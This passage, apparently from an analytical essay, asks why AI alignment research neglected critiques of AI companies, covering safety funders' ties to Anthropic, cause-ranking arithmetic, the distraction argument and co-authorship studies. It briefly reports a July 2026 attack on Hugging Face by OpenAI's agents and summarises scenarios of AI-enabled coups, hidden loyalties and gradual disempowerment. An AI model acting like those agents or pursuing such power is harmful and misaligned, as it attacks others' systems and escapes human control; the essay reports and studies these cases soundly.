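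The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, had joined the company by early 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Several funders of safety research have also bought shares in Anthropic. In May 2021 the company announced its first large investment round, led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (whose foundation funds some safety research) and the organisation now called Macroscopic. FTX later invested $500 million. After FTX went bankrupt, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying its customers.

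These ties are a serious conflict of interest, but they don't explain which critiques the field neglected most. Concentration of power is the least neglected of the three. If funders were protecting their investments, it should be the most neglected, because a successful campaign to break up or restrain the largest AI companies would probably cost Anthropic's investors far more than better pay for labellers would. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce the value of Anthropic shares.

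In response to this suspicion, Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and argued that philanthropy should pay for oversight because governments are slow and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes one financial motive, but it doesn't affect friendships or the hope of attracting donations from Anthropic's founders and staff.

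Some critics have wondered whether OpenAI would exist without its grant from Open Philanthropy. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had gone over the history with Karnofsky gave "effectively 0%" probability to OpenAI never having started without the grant, and thought it more likely that OpenAI would have looked for new investors sooner. The comment responds to the charge that the grant created a dangerous company, but doesn't address whether the relationship affected later grants.

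Dependence on AI wealth may become a bigger problem than any past investment. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* discusses Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November. TNW warns that as more of this grant money comes from AI shares, a market fall would cut the budget for scrutiny when it was most needed. So far the case also shows that a philanthropic grant can pay for an embarrassing investigation. But OpenAI had invited the investigators in, and a grantee studying a company's treatment of labellers could not expect such an invitation.

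Some funders avoid this conflict of interest. Astralis, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It funds work to make advanced AI secure and beneficial, but even without the conflict of interest, it has shown no particular interest in data work.

### Funders of AI ethics

Other foundations do fund work on the critiques. When Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021, after leaving Google, five funders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, gave it a total of $3.7 million. The institute has since supported the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. In October 2025 Ford, MacArthur, the Omidyar Network and seven other foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million joint programme. Its five areas are labour and the economy, democracy, education, culture and security.

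Humanity AI will therefore spend about $100 million a year on average, a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Even if a fifth of that went to labour, the $20 million a year would have to cover everything from job losses to workplace surveillance, and data work would get only part of it. A researcher choosing between the two fields would almost certainly notice the difference.

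But the existence of these funders also counts against money as a complete explanation. AI ethics researchers could apply to them for grants to study corporate power and labour, yet data work was the main topic of only 1.4% of the ethics papers in Silva's count. The grants may have been too small, or may have paid for reports and organising that never became conference papers.

Asked why Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy, Berger told Smith that the problem is "not as neglected" as others. By that standard data work should be attractive, since few people study it and few funders pay for it. Coefficient must therefore think it less important, or harder to improve, than the causes it does support. The priority it gives catastrophic risk explains only part of this, because Coefficient also spends heavily on present harms. It has allocated $1 billion to the global health charities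 recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. A funder that compares causes this way could care a great deal about poor people in Kenya and still decide that malaria nets would help them more than a study of labellers' contracts.

Some funders show signs of wider interests. In June 2026 Coefficient invited proposals on the health and economic effects of advanced AI, especially in poorer countries, and expected to spend $10–30 million (ASU's *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). It sought research and policy work, so a study of data workers might have qualified. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a safety fund that lists concentration of power among its subjects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now has a Fairness track, which accounted for $8 million of its 2026 main round, but the name alone doesn't show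 that any of that money went to research on labour.

A safety funder now lists concentration of power separately, while data work still has to fit under a broader heading. But alignment researchers were writing about power before the Beckers fund opened in September 2026, so in this case the funder may have followed the field.

### Steering or selection?

Suppose a graduate student wants to study labellers' pay, finds no grant for it, and accepts one for interpretability. The funder has steered that student away from studying pay. Another student always wanted to work on interpretability, and the same grant lets them leave a job in advertising. The funder has only selected someone who already shared its priorities. With enough students of either kind, the field ends up with many people studying interpretability and very few studying pay.

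Steering and selection would call for different remedies. If funders steered students away from data work, new grants for it should bring them back, but the grants would do little if funders had selected people who never wanted to study it. Even pure selection gives funders great influence, because the people they support go on to train others and judge their work.

Most of the public evidence suggests that funders selected researchers who were already doing work they favored. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million for Redwood because of Redwood's record on agendas it had pioneered, and it presents its larger grants as a way for strong teams to do more of what they already wanted to do. Steering is easier to see among people who come from outside the field. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after their first conversation, to set up an institute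 that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant is openly meant to change what people study, but those mathematicians would otherwise have been doing mathematics, so it takes nobody away from research on data work.

Public grant databases can't show whether funders steered the field away from these critiques, because they list only the recipients, often with the grant described as general support, and leave out rejected applications. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified 89 organisations by looking at their websites and found that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI. This classification is useful for comparing AI with biosecurity, but it is far too coarse to show whether anyone proposed a study of wages.

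Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would provide better evidence. In 2026 a small fund called grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million to 33 of 581 applicant projects. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects went without its money. If the unsuccessful applicants kept working on the same subjects, supported by savings or a university job, the grants probably didn't determine what they studied. Money mattered more if they switched to subjects another funder would support. The comparison would be most informative for applicants who had already written about labour or corporate power, though there may be very few of them.

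Another test is to compare researchers' papers from before and after a sudden change in their funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals, made 100–200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and then closed. Anyone with a list of its past grantees could make this comparison. The same comparison for the Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022, would cover a larger sum of money and several more years of papers.

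Rejected proposals would show whether researchers ever sought funding for this work. Manifund publishes proposals, including those that fail to raise money, so a researcher could count how many concern data work and how they fared. Coefficient could do the same for its call for proposals on poorer countries, which closed in August 2026. If alignment researchers applied to study data work once there was money for it, that would be good evidence that earlier calls had kept them away. If almost all the applications came from development economists and public health specialists, the lack of grants would look much less important as an explanation.

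## Does putting catastrophe first push present harms out?

Many people in AI safety choose problems by estimating how much good one more person could do, and on their usual assumptions catastrophic risk ranks far above data workers' pay. Someone who reasons this way can fully accept the critique and still not work on it. This ranking helps explain why the field took up concentration of power but not data work. It doesn't explain why the field so readily took up bias, which is also a present harm. There is also little sign that worry about catastrophe has reduced research on other harms.

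### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The best-known guide to this reasoning is 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit with roots in effective altruism that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It compares problems on three measures. Scale is the number of people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already gets. Tractability, which the guide calls solvability, is how easy it is to make progress. The three roughly multiply, and together they give the good that one extra person can do:

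$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

The neglect of data work is a reason to prioritise it. The guide estimates that if two problems are similar in scale but one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder. But even if neglect made progress on a problem a hundred times easier, a problem a million times larger would still rank far higher.

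80,000 Hours scored AI risk in 2016 as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. 80,000 Hours' current list puts loss of control over powerful AI first and the use of AI to seize power second. Funders who follow such a ranking will rarely pay for research on wages.

80,000 Hours states the assumptions behind its list. It expects that AI able to match people at most tasks will transform the world, possibly soon. It gives special weight to risks of extinction, counts the interests of future generations, and accepts work that may well achieve nothing if the possible gain is large enough. Without these assumptions, it says, AI would stand out less, and global health and factory farming would move up. If only future generations and animals were left out, AI risk would plausibly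 stay near the top because of the danger to people alive today.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and a grant for alignment research cuts that chance by one part in a million, from 10% to 9.99999%. Among 8 billion people, the expected number of lives saved is:

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.000001 = 800$$

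If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, the same proportional cut saves 8.

Now suppose a grant of the same size pays for a campaign that doubles the pay of 10,000 data workers for a year. Comparing the two grants requires a moral judgement about how much extra pay is worth as much as a life. If doubling 100 people's pay for a year is worth as much as saving one life, the campaign is worth 100 lives. That is less than the alignment grant is worth if the risk of extinction is 10%, but far more than it is worth if the risk is 0.1%. The two grants are worth the same if the risk is 1.25%.

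| Assumptions | Alignment grant (lives) | Pay campaign (equivalent lives) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk; pay doubles for one year | 800 | 100 |
| 0.1% risk; pay doubles for one year | 8 | 100 |
| 10% risk, but the grant cuts it by one part in a billion | 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.1% risk, counting future people who outnumber the living a thousand to one | about 8,000 | 100 |
| 10% risk; pay stays doubled for ten years | 800 | 1,000 |
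| 10% risk; the campaign has a one in ten chance of success | 800 | 10 |

Much of the public argument is about the size of the risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction. At 5%, the alignment grant would be worth 400 lives. But the number with the least support is the one-in-a-million reduction in risk. Anyone can check on a payslip whether a labeller's pay has doubled, but nobody can observe the risk falling from 10% to 9.99999%. A researcher could accept the 10% and still doubt that a typical alignment paper reduces it at all.

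Giving up the focus on catastrophe wouldn't make data work the top priority, either. The 80,000 Hours guide puts the price of saving a life with antimalarial medicines, one of the cheapest ways to do it, at about $3,000. If each grant in the example were $1 million, spending one on these medicines would save about 330 people. That does more good than a one-year pay rise for 10,000 labellers, and the comparison doesn't depend on any assumption about AI. Moderate harms to a limited number of people, like those in data work, usually rank low in this kind of comparison.

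The calculation also treats the pay rise as a gift, but the critics argue that the companies owe it. An employer who underpays staff can't justify it by pointing out that the money would save more lives in a malaria clinic. A donor with no connection to the labellers can reasonably apply the three measures, but they are less suitable for an alignment researcher whose method depends on the labellers' judgements and who may share some responsibility for how the company treats them.

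### The distraction argument

Critics often claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The argument had appeared mostly in the press until Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out in steps. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

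- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

If it does all this, the argument concludes, it distracts people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the argument. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains the rise better than warnings about extinction do. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. And academics and civil society groups, not just executives, signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper is not neutral, though its point about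 ChatGPT is a good one.

The distraction argument is more convincing when it focuses on scarce resources rather than hype. A researcher can spend a given week on only one project, and a parliament can debate only so many bills. The definition of "safety" also matters, because if it comes to mean preventing catastrophe, an official with a safety budget may be unable to spend it on labellers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the similar view that influential AI governance agendas can make well-documented harms harder to see.

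Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities that oblige them to add safeguards once a model reaches them. According to Silva, these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. This pattern doesn't show that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination, because a company that had never heard of extinction risk might not have bound itself on discrimination either.

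### What Hoes and Gilardi measured

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen and how much it would matter.

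As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

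One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for false positives, and the result then just missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted *P* of 0.051, when the cut-off is 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points. Its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as 0.42. The paper's title is a little firmer than these mixed results, but a large distraction effect on public opinion now looks unlikely.

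The experiments are much weaker evidence about alignment research. They measured what members of the public thought just after reading headlines, while a researcher's agenda forms over years of training, grant applications and conversations with colleagues. The immediate harms that worried participants included bias, misinformation and job losses, which are already familiar to the public. A person can be very worried about both extinction and labellers' pay but still have to choose one as a PhD topic. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

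### Has safety research crowded anything out?

Published papers are better evidence on this question. If safety had pushed ethics out of the conferences, ethics research should have shrunk as safety research grew quickly. In Silva's count it grew instead, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6% to 6.0% of all accepted papers. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 and stayed between 5% and 7% of ethics research every year. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%. Ethics research might have grown faster without the competition from safety.

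This fits the reply that attention to one risk can raise attention to others. It fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought people and money into every kind of AI research. Some of the people who came because they feared extinction would otherwise have worked in physics or mathematics, so their arrival didn't take researchers away from studying wages.

Most safety papers aren't openly about catastrophe. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva counts these as all of the field's work on catastrophic risk. That count is too low, because someone who studies the inside of a model may be trying to prevent a catastrophe without mentioning it in the abstract. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found, in an earlier review, a great deal of safety research on practical faults in current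 systems. An engineer who makes a classifier more robust to noisy labels has probably never compared harm to data workers with the risk of extinction. Such researchers can't have left the critique aside because they ranked catastrophe above present harm.

### Concentration of power as a catastrophe

If putting catastrophe first keeps critiques of AI companies out of alignment research, we would expect alignment researchers to take up a critique once someone presents it as a route to catastrophe. Concentration of power can test this, because several writers have presented it that way.

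Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questioned the usual picture of a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent machine. On her "accumulative" account, many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock brings them down. In her scenario, set in 2040, surveillance has eroded privacy, a handful of technology conglomerates control the best AI, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and governments that nobody trusts can't recover. The scenario includes versions of the critiques about the taking of data and the concentration of power, but not the one about data work. Kasirzadeh chose social risks that could have a large effect on whole systems, and it's hard to see how low pay for data workers in Nairobi would have that effect.

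In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could lead to catastrophe without a sudden shock. In their account, economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and taxes. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and companies or governments that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. This is hard to correct through politics, because those who profit from automation can use their wealth to influence it. Eventually people may be unable to secure even their basic needs.

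Much of this overlaps with the critics' concerns, but Kulveit and colleagues explicitly decline to argue about whether present institutions are ethical or just. They treat labour as work that AI will replace, rather than as work that goes into making AI. They want readers to consider power passing to AI systems as well as to a small group of people. This extension is reasonable, but it leaves less room for a complaint against particular companies.

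Work on AI-enabled coups still treats people as the threat. Forethought, a research organisation, published an analysis of the subject in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), first published that April and updated in December, explains the basic idea. A coup normally needs many people to go along with it, and they may refuse. Someone who controls enough military AI could stage a coup without them. Officials might train the systems to obey one leader instead of the law, a developer might give them a secret loyalty, or an attacker might hack many systems at once.

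In the profile's fictional scenario, executives of a company called Apex AI gain control of the American government's AI project and, through it, of most important decisions. The profile also calls today's concentration of power "a problem in its own right". But it notes that no company yet earns even 1% of the world's output, and it gives its highest priority to the far more extreme concentration that AI might bring. The promising remedies it lists include better security inside companies and audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties. A company could pass these audits and still buy up its suppliers, or secretly pay for the benchmark that the public uses to judge it.

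The prediction therefore holds for concentration of power, but alignment research took up a narrower version of that concern than critics had in mind. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, identifies another loss. He objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, and that they include feedback that speeds the slide but omit feedback that might slow it. Strikes, protest movements and political conflict could change the outcome. The Kenyan labellers who formed an association are a small example of such opposition, which has very little role in scenarios of this kind.

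A single successful case is also limited evidence for the ranking. Interest in AI-enabled coups may have grown because AI became more capable and its makers richer, whatever anyone thought about priorities. AI bias is a bigger difficulty because alignment researchers took it up without first linking it to extinction, so a link to catastrophe is evidently not the only way into the field.

### Why data work had no such route

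The harm done to data workers is hard to present as a catastrophe because it doesn't grow as the technology becomes more powerful. A more capable model makes a coup easier without making a labeller's working day any worse, and it may take the job away. The harm also falls on people with little influence over the institutions whose collapse catastrophe scenarios describe.

Poor working conditions for data workers could conceivably contribute to catastrophe in at least two ways. If exhausted raters consistently misjudge answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest they might, developers could train a powerful model towards the wrong goals. A badly paid labeller might also accept a bribe to corrupt the training data. Either argument could interest a safety team, but both treat the worker as a danger to the model, so the team could respond by monitoring workers more closely instead of paying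 them better.

A third possibility would keep the workers' interests in view. Kulveit and colleagues name strikes and boycotts among the ways people steer an economy, and expect unions to lose leverage as AI alternatives appear. Data workers train the systems that may replace them, so they would be a natural group in which to study that loss early. Their pay would still matter mainly as a warning of what might happen to everyone else.

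### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Some critics think the ranking itself is biased. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced much of AI safety's intellectual ancestry to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. In Silva's summary, these schools inherited eugenicist ideas about intelligence and promise a technological paradise while warning that the same technology could destroy humanity. The warning hasn't stopped believers from building the technology and may encourage them to build it before others do.

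Silva extends the argument using the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. Silva concludes that AI safety reserves the word "catastrophe" for events that would affect him, and classifies the lasting harm that racism does to Black people as "bias". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint about colonialism, accusing wealthy groups in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

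An idea's origins can't show that it is false, so a misaligned AI could be dangerous even though people with terrible views may have shaped the concept of intelligence. Silva's most useful evidence concerns safety measures that go wrong. Several papers found that toxic-language filters and some alignment training harm racialised users, particularly speakers of African American English. These are failures of safety techniques, yet the researchers who found them presented them as ethics problems. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. This supports Silva's claim that the boundary between safety and ethics doesn't simply follow the severity of a harm. But the researchers chose those words themselves, so the pattern may reflect where they expected sympathetic readers as much as anything safety researchers did to exclude them.

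Definitions affect the ranking, even when nobody intends a bias. Swoboda and colleagues propose defining existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction. Kasirzadeh also includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's ability to thrive. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count under her definition and might not under theirs. Neither definition would cover the exploitation of a few thousand workers, however severe.

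Some of the people criticised have openly defended the ranking. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines smarter than people were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva quotes both as evidence for the charge. One can also read them as claims about the size of the harms, which would hold whoever the victims of discrimination were.

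Hinton's case helps to separate ranking present harms lower from fear of an employer. Swoboda and colleagues report that he left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely. He could then have taken up Gebru's complaints about the company, but according to Kasirzadeh, he told CNN that his concerns were different and that Gebru's were not "existentially serious". Someone who sincerely ranked those harms lower would behave this way. But this is only one case, and Hinton was a famous scientist near the end of his career, with far less to lose than most alignment researchers.

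The 80,000 Hours list contains a reply of sorts to Gebru and Torres, though it doesn't answer them by name. The organisation tries to value everyone's interests more equally, wherever and whenever they live, and says this often means putting the world's poorest people, animals or future generations ahead of citizens of rich countries. It also concedes that judgements of scale depend on values and that its ordering is almost certainly wrong in places. If everyone's interests count equally, a labeller in Nairobi matters as much as an engineer in San Francisco. The critics could accept that and still object, because counting everyone equally doesn't take into account who caused a harm or who profits from it.

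## Did the division from AI ethics keep the critiques out?

AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate communities, and an alignment researcher who seldom reads ethics papers could easily miss the little they contain about data work. But the separation is less complete than the best-known figures suggest. Many ethics papers appear at the same conferences as safety papers, and complaints about bias have spread from one field to the other. Alignment researchers who followed a public quarrel in March 2023 also encountered all three critiques of AI companies, so ignorance can't explain what they did afterwards.

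### Who writes papers with whom

The most detailed measurement of the division is *Mind the Gap!*, by Roytburg and Miller. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language technology, and three on ethics or secure and trustworthy AI. They kept the papers that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

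Each paper's score is the share of its matching keywords that come from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1 and counts as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords scores 0 and counts as pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, combining all of each author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had co-written a paper.

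The main result was that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. This share is called the network's homophily.

A high figure can arise by chance. If 90% of authors belonged to one field, most links would join members of that field whatever anyone preferred. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two null models, which are artificial networks that show what chance alone would produce. For one, they kept every link and dealt out the labels "safety" and "ethics" again at random. For the other, they kept each author's label and number of co-authors but redrew who was linked to whom. They repeated each procedure 1,000 times, and the real homophily was significantly higher than in either model. Their percentages imply that safety authors account for about 55% of the ends of links and ethics authors for 45%, so random pairing would give roughly

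$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 \approx 0.51$$

The real preference for one's own side is therefore strong. But Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field, which can't be right under their own rules. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because it would have to score both 1 and 0. In a network of such authors, homophily would be 100%. The links between the two sides must involve authors with mixed records, and Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned these authors to whichever side they leaned towards.

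Of the 4,564 people in the network, 2,328 (51%) have mixed records, compared with 1,233 on the safety side and 1,003 on the ethics side. A mixed record can mean very little, since "interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one. Someone who studies the inside of models could qualify without having read anything about society. Still, half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both fields, which is hard to reconcile with a complete separation between them.

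The method also creates some of the similarity it measures. If two students co-write two papers on jailbreaks, both get the same label from those papers. Shuffling the labels removes that connection, so a comparison with the shuffled network can't correct for it.

### Bridges between the fields

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results are for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author.

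Most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. The figure is 86.4% with shuffled labels and 77.0% with redrawn links. In any co-authorship network, a few prolific people lie on most of the short routes.

The lengths of the chains are more informative. The table shows the share of pairs connected by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps. Two people are one step apart if they have written a paper together.

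| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of the mixed pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random, so there is some separation. But a typical ethics author can reach a larger share of safety authors than of other ethics authors. The ethics side is loosely connected, perhaps because it draws on many disciplines. By seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

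### What co-authorship leaves out

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, but the explanation based on division is mostly about what researchers read, and people read far more papers than they write. They chose co-authorship over citations because it shows active collaboration, and they acknowledge that it doesn't capture other kinds of intellectual exchange. Like Silva, they also left out preprints and company reports.

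Alignment researchers can come across AI ethics without going to FAccT, and Silva's figures give a rough idea of how often the two fields publish at the same conferences. Silva counted 4,226 ethics papers, but the three ethics conferences in that study published only 1,708 papers in total. At least 2,518 of the ethics papers, about 60%, must therefore have appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences, which also publish most of the peer-reviewed technical work on safety.

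Sharing a conference is a weak kind of contact, though, since NeurIPS alone had 5,286 papers in 2025. If an alignment researcher picked 50 ethics papers at random from Silva's collection, about 21 would be mainly about fairness and discrimination. The expected number on labour and data work is 0.7, with an even chance of finding none. Alignment researchers who read only a little AI ethics could therefore see plenty about bias and almost nothing about labellers, even if they had no preference between the two.

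This is the best case for the claim that the division kept the critiques out. It depends as much on how little AI ethics publishes about data work as on the distance between the fields, and it applies only to people who learned about the critiques from papers.

### The pause letter

Bristow and colleagues trace the two communities to different disciplines. AI ethics came from work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Alignment research has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control, though many people now in the field joined because they wanted to prevent human extinction. Both fields began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI*, and ethics soon had its own conferences.

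Some newcomers didn't know there were two fields. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That November he said in a talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

The quarrel reached a much wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols (the text is in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023)).

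The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, to support its warning about AI that competes with human intelligence. Gebru complained that this misinterpreted the work (Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*). Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The letter's writers had evidently come across at least one famous ethics paper, but they used it to support their own concerns.

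Several critics of the letter raised the conduct of AI companies. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that it did nothing about present harms, including the unpaid use of artworks and writings, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's social effects, said the letter overlooked the likelihood that companies such as Google and Microsoft would dominate the American market (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*).

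On 31 March Gebru and her three listed co-authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper replied through her Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of the real dangers: "worker exploitation and massive data theft" for the profit of a few organisations, the spread of synthetic media, and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people". The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

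All three critiques therefore appeared in one short, widely reported text. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the pause as evidence that the two communities share a critique of unrestrained AI development. Many people who signed the pause letter do share that critique, but the letter is an odd example of common ground, given this reply.

### Schism or misunderstanding?

In July 2023, Bender objected to journalists' talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. The word implies that the two were once one community, which she called ahistorical in a post that OODA Loop excerpted. The fields' separate origins support her. If the communities were always separate, the question is why the critiques did not enter alignment research, rather than why they were expelled from it.

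Bristow and colleagues collected each side's complaints about the other. Ethics researchers called worries about extinction pseudo-religious and untethered from reality, and some dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". One critic complained that talk of a machine destroying the world meant "we're not talking about humans being underpaid". People on the alignment side dismissed the ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" or arguments about status.

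They reject these stereotypes and stress that many people fit neither camp. Even so, they withheld some references to protect individuals and chose not to name the people who commented on their draft. That caution suggests speaking across the divide could be uncomfortable.

Some people did cross the division between alignment and AI ethics. Gebru, the ethics researcher Abeba Birhane and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on alignment at MIT, all signed a 2023 statement on present harms from AI, hosted by FAccT. Researchers from Google DeepMind signed too, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. However, signing a statement takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a research project.

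The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has worked mostly on safety, takes a conciliatory view. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reviewed the literature expecting to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, who feared that safety was taking their attention and money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly found that ethics papers are more often confrontational, while safety papers more often favor coexistence or bridging. Safety researchers may also find it easier to stay polite because their field has more money.

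In the version published in 2026, Häggström argues that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. He cites a remark in which Hinton ranked the danger of superhuman AI above bias and discrimination. Häggström objects that Gebru and Torres cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton added that bias and discrimination are "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Silva uses the same shortened quotation. In the full sentence, Hinton still puts extinction first, but he does not sound indifferent to bias and discrimination.

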